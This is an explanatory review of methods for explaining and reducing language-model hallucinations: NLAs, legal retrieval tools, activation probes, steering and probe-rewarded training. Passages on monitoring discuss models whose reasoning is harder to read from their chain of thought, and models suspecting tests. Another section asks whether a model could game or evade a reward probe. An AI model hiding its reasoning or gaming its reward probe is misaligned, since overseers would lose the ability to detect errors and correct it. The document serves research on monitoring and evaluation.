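One group added the same sentence about destroying Carthage to every warm-start example for an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B, and reinforcement learning soon removed it. A sentence that never varies takes up space without carrying any information about the activation.

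False statements were much harder to remove. In another version, the group told Claude to make every statement in the examples false. The resulting NLA explained 68 percent of the variance, compared with 70 percent for one with a normal warm start. A Claude model that graded the claims against the text rated only 0.7 percent of them as true, compared with 7.6 percent for the normal version. The normal version's rate had fallen from 21 percent during reinforcement learning, whereas Anthropic found that the rate stayed steady in its own models.

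A few true words may account for much of the reconstruction score. Claude's false examples usually quoted the last words of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the part about those words reached 67 percent. The Qwen results also shouldn't be applied directly to Anthropic's larger models. The same forum post reports that the text supported 64 percent of thematic claims about Opus 4.6's activations, 28 percent of claims about names and 24 percent of claims about details.

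Another post, on a newer Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, proposes changing the reward. It reports that about 90 percent of the specific names, numbers and quotations in the descriptions had no support in the text. But replacing them with others of the same kind damaged the reconstruction three times as much as changing the themes did. The reconstructor had apparently learned what the false details stood for, as with the imaginary Golden Gate Bridge.

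The proposed reward therefore includes a second term, the share of names and numbers in the description that also occur in the original text. If a description mentions "Jake" and "17" and only "Jake" is in the text, this share is 50 percent. After 800 training steps with the new reward, the share rose from 12 to 42 percent, and the variance explained was slightly higher than before.

This suggests that false details aren't necessary for a good reconstruction. However, the new term only checks for exact matches, so a description could score highly by listing the right names and still get the relation between them wrong. The term also can't check claims about the model's reasoning, because the reasoning isn't in the text. A verbalizer trained this way might become more convincing without becoming more accurate about that reasoning.

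### Use in monitoring

NLAs take a lot of compute to run, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. In May 2026, Anthropic considered them impractical for reading every token of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring during training. It used them mainly in investigations, where researchers can choose which tokens to examine and use other methods to check what they find.

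By December, the company's interpretability team had made monitoring one of its main priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team has shifted from trying to understand models completely to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

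Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Tools that translate activations into text could serve as such monitors even if some of their claims are false. Errors matter less in a monitor than in an explanation for a user, if the monitor only selects conversations that someone then checks. But an NLA takes so much compute that it can be run on only a sample of a long conversation, and it may miss the part that matters. In one safety test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on 50 random tokens from each transcript. The model openly wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected this suspicion.

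## Do explanations reduce hallucinations or only flag them?

A citation or a probe's score makes an answer more accurate only if a person or a system acts on it. SelfCite, for example, improved a model's citations but left its answers about as accurate as before, whereas RARR rewrote statements to fit the evidence it found. A system can also use an explanation to withhold an answer, start a search, change the model's activations or train the model. Several of these methods reduce false statements, but part of the reduction often comes from answering fewer questions.

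### Retrieval in legal research

Lawyers need a source for almost everything they write, and vendors have marketed RAG as the solution to invented cases. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial tools on 202 preregistered questions. Most were about general legal matters, a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

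The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. They counted it as incomplete if the tool declined to respond, didn't address the question or gave correct information without a citation.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
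| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17–19% |

Without any documents, GPT-4 hallucinated on 43 percent of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval probably explains some of the difference, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The prompt told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have encouraged it to guess.

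The tools also answered different shares of the questions. Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 21 percent of its complete answers, Westlaw in 44 percent and Ask Practical Law AI in nearly half. Ask Practical Law AI's overall hallucination rate was low largely because it seldom gave a full answer. Magesh and colleagues found that when Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI did respond, their answers were not more trustworthy than GPT-4's by a statistically significant margin. Westlaw's answers were the longest, at 350 words on average, so they had more chances to include an error.

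Many of the errors involved real cases. When asked about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI described a real case that another judge had decided. Westlaw cited a Supreme Court decision as support for the opposite of what the Court had held. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, but they were hallucination-free only in that the links led to real documents.

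These tests took place between March and May 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the products have changed since then. A newer test by Vals AI put 210 questions to ChatGPT and three smaller legal tools. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports accuracy of 79 to 81 percent for all four, compared with 71 percent for lawyers. ChatGPT could search the web, so the test didn't compare systems with and without retrieval. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and LexisNexis did not take part, so the results don't show whether their tools have improved.

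According to LLRX, a randomized trial with 127 law students found that those with a RAG tool made about as many hallucination errors in their finished work as those without AI, while those with OpenAI's o1-preview and no retrieval made more. Both tools made the students much more productive. But the tools used different models, so the difference in errors may not come from retrieval alone.

Fabricated citations still reach the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The count depends on how many people use AI and how often someone notices an error, so it isn't an error rate.

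Automatic checking could help, but it produces many false alarms. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted errors into excerpts from legal briefs and asked AI systems to find them. GPT-5, working as an agent, found 84 percent of the errors and had an F1 score of 55 percent, which together imply a precision of about 41 percent, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. It also needed about 15 steps per excerpt.

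### Stopping when a probe fires

A system that monitors a model's activations can stop an answer before the user sees it. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. If their probe gave any token a score above 0.5, the software stopped the answer and returned a message such as "I don't know".

Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 28 to 50 percent, while the share of questions it attempted fell from 76 to 19 percent. The table converts the published percentages for all five models into answers per 1,000 questions.

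| Model | Right, no probe | Wrong, no probe | Right, with probe | Wrong, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 212 | 549 | 96 | 95 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 55 | 240 | 29 | 47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54 | 544 | 21 | 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 81 | 11 | 11 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44 | 750 | 13 | 99 |

For Llama-3.3-70B, the probe blocked 454 wrong answers and 116 right ones. Whether it helps overall depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns 1 point, the probe raises the total score as long as a wrong answer loses more than about 0.26 points (116/454).

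The probe helps, but it may not help enough. If a wrong answer loses a full point, as in the AA-Omniscience test, the model scores −337 without the probe and +1 with it. A program that always writes "I don't know" would score 0. Obeso and colleagues conclude that meaningfully reducing hallucinations requires losing about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical.

The test is hard for these models, so the trade-off looks worse than it would on everyday questions. A model that already answers most questions correctly would have fewer errors to block, though a larger share of the probe's flags might then be false alarms.

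### Searching instead of stopping

A flag could also trigger a search. In one design, the model drafts a sentence, and if the draft contains a low-probability token, the software searches for evidence and the model rewrites the sentence. A probe could trigger the search instead. Searching only after a flag avoids searches for facts the model seems likely to get right without them.

The SimpleQA figures give a rough idea of what such a system could achieve. Llama-3.3-70B's probe would trigger a search for 570 of the 761 questions the model tried to answer. If the model got 80 percent of those right after searching, it would give 552 right answers and 209 wrong ones overall, far more right answers than if it had abstained on those 570.

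However, the probe never flagged 95 of those wrong answers, so the system would not search for them. If searching worked equally well for every question, searching for all 761 would give 609 right answers and 152 wrong ones. Using the probe would avoid only a quarter of the searches and give 57 fewer right answers. Searching only for flagged answers makes more sense when the model is usually right without help, or when searches often return bad evidence. RARR, for instance, changed a correct statement because it found a misleading page.

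### Steering away from confabulation

Steering could also discourage a model from inventing facts. An early method from 2023, inference-time intervention, added directions associated with truthful answers to the model's activations. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) used several types of prompt to build a dataset of models inventing facts about unknown entities, then extracted directions associated with confabulation. Steering along these directions changed the models' behavior with what they describe as minimal disruption.

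This is evidence that the directions affect whether a model confabulates. In practice, it is hard to choose a steering strength that stops made-up answers without suppressing correct ones. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened Gemma's unknown-name feature, the model also refused a question about a well-known basketball player. Steering also can't supply a fact that the model never learned. If that fact is who placed the last rivet in the Sydney Harbour Bridge, steering can at best make the model respond that it doesn't know.

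### Training a model to correct itself

Prasad and colleagues used probes to train a model to deal with its own doubtful claims. Their method, which they call reinforcement learning from feature rewards, works as follows with Gemma-3-12B:

1. The model writes a long factual answer, and two probes find the claims that it may have invented.
2. For each of these claims, the software asks the model, in a separate context, whether it wants to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and has it write a suitable response.
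3. A frozen copy of the original model reads the response, and a probe on the copy's activations scores whether it has resolved the problem.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to write responses with higher scores.

Retractions and corrections have separate probes because they require different things. If the model has written that the bridge opened in 1935, a good retraction says that the date may be wrong, while a good correction has to give the right date, 1932. Retractions are easier, so a model trained on the scores alone might learn to retract everything. The researchers therefore adjusted the rewards to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions near 60 to 40.

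The reward for a response is a product:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

A correction's reward is the product of its legibility, relevance and probe scores. The frozen model rates the first two in words. A correction that gets 0.9 for legibility, 1 for relevance and 0.8 from the probe has a reward of 0.72. A response that is illegible or off-topic gets almost no reward, even if its probe score is high.

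The probes learned to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had graded sample responses using web search. Computing the rewards with Gemini for the first 300 training steps would have cost an estimated $344,000, while computing them with probes cost about $3,800.

The probes are also useful after training. For each doubtful claim, the system can sample 32 responses, choose the most common action and keep the response with the highest score. In a comparison using 256 samples from the original model, selecting responses with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than selecting them by Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. Obeso and colleagues similarly found that models were poor at judging sentences from their own long answers when asked directly, with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.68.

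### What makes up the 58 percent

With all of these parts running, the system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Out of every 100 hallucinations that the original would have produced:

- 10 disappeared because the trained model made fewer errors by default,
- 35 disappeared because the software inserted the model's retractions and corrections into the answer as it was being written, which made the rest of the answer more accurate,
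- 13 disappeared because the model retracted or corrected them, after subtracting any new errors,
- 42 remained.

Training alone reduced hallucinations by 10 percent, and a user who ran the trained model without the probes would get only that benefit. The untrained model achieved a reduction of roughly 31 percent when it had the probes and inserted its own responses into the text. Much of the improvement therefore comes from interrupting the model when it seems to be wrong.

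The system is better at withdrawing false claims than at replacing them with correct ones. The probes caught 56 percent of hallucinations. Of those, the model corrected 22 percent, properly retracted another 36 percent, and mishandled the rest. For every 100 hallucinations, that is about 12 corrections and 20 retractions.

Some of the reduction in hallucinations also comes from making fewer claims. Answers with retractions and corrections in the text contained 59.1 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 for the original model. This 7 percent drop is too small to explain most of the reduction, though the missing claims may have been the ones most likely to be wrong. Without the retractions and corrections, the trained model made about as many claims as the original (63.4), so its 10 percent improvement doesn't come from making fewer claims.

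Prasad and colleagues found little damage to the model's other abilities. On ten standard benchmarks, most scores moved by less than a percentage point. The largest drop was from 69.2 to 67.2 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Gemini chose the trained model's answer in 50.9 percent of 1,000 paired comparisons. But the benchmarks are a weak check on reasoning and could easily miss a loss of mathematical ability, because the original model scored only 23 percent on MATH in the researchers' setup, far below the 84 percent its developer reports. In rare cases, repeated insertions also made the text degenerate.

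The results also call for caution because Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades. The system could therefore learn Gemini's mistakes and be graded as improving. The researchers checked many labels by hand, but an evaluation by independent fact-checkers would be more convincing.

### Does training on a probe make it less reliable?

A model trained with rewards from a probe might learn to get high scores from the probe without becoming more accurate. It could change its activations so that the probe no longer detects hallucinations, or write text that scores well regardless of its accuracy.

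The experiment's design largely prevented the model from earning reward by changing its activations. During training, the reward probes read the frozen copy of the model, so the model being trained could affect its score only through the text it wrote. The probes that flag doubtful claims supplied no reward. The model could still have learned to write persuasive but false corrections. If it had, the probes' scores would have risen while Gemini's grades did not. Instead, the share of responses that Gemini graded successful rose during training.

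Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's activations. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 responses, once with activations from the original model and once with activations from the trained one. The success rates were almost the same, which suggests that the probes could still rank responses correctly, though this result came from a single training run.

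The evidence is less clear for the probe that estimates whether a claim is invented. It missed many hallucinations in use, but the fixed threshold and the difficulty of finding the claims could explain this just as well as the training. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would need to run the probe on the same marked text before and after it.

The model trained for only 360 steps. Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in this case, fixing errors was easier to learn than evading the probe, but accept that more training could change this. A developer using the method would therefore need a separate check that never contributes to the reward.

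### A claim of zero hallucination

Pandya (2026), in *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, reports that training on answers with citations reduced hallucination to 0.0 percent in some models, mainly three from Google's older Flan-T5 family. Pandya trained six models with 250 million to 7 billion parameters to chat in English and Hindi. Each prompt contained numbered passages, and the training answers cited them with phrases such as "According to [1]".

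The Flan-T5 models' hallucination rates were already low before training. The smallest model started at 0.5 percent, and the highest rate in the family at any stage was 9 percent. But the three models did poorly on a separate measure, in which entailment software checks answers for factual consistency. They scored only about 0.1 after training, while a fully consistent set of answers should score close to 1. Entailment software can misjudge casual dialogue, so the low score doesn't prove that most answers were false, but it is hard to reconcile with a hallucination rate of zero.

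The two results would make sense if the hallucination rate counts something narrower than false or unsupported statements. Pandya describes it as the share of responses with unsupported claims. But in the training reward, the "hallucination penalty" applies when a model cites a passage number that doesn't exist, such as [7] when there are three passages. If the evaluation used the same rule, a rate of zero would mean only that the models never cited a nonexistent passage, and an answer that cited the archive page for the wrong year would pass.

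The results for LLaMA-3.2-1B are consistent with this reading. It also reached 0.0 percent in English, but its English answers contained no citations, so it could not have cited a nonexistent passage. Pandya suggests that the model avoided specific claims, but in a published example it made one, telling a customer that they couldn't bring their own alcohol to a particular restaurant. A blank answer also contains no unsupported claims, and one of the Flan-T5 models produced only blank answers at one stage of training.

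Pandya also ran a more informative test, removing the cited passage and measuring the share of citations that disappeared. For the two smaller Flan-T5 models, this share rose from about 65 percent before training to around 90 percent after, which is good evidence that their citations came to depend on the passages. For Mistral-7B, it fell from 77 percent to zero. The trained model kept citing passages that were no longer in the prompt, though its reported hallucination rate was 1.4 percent.
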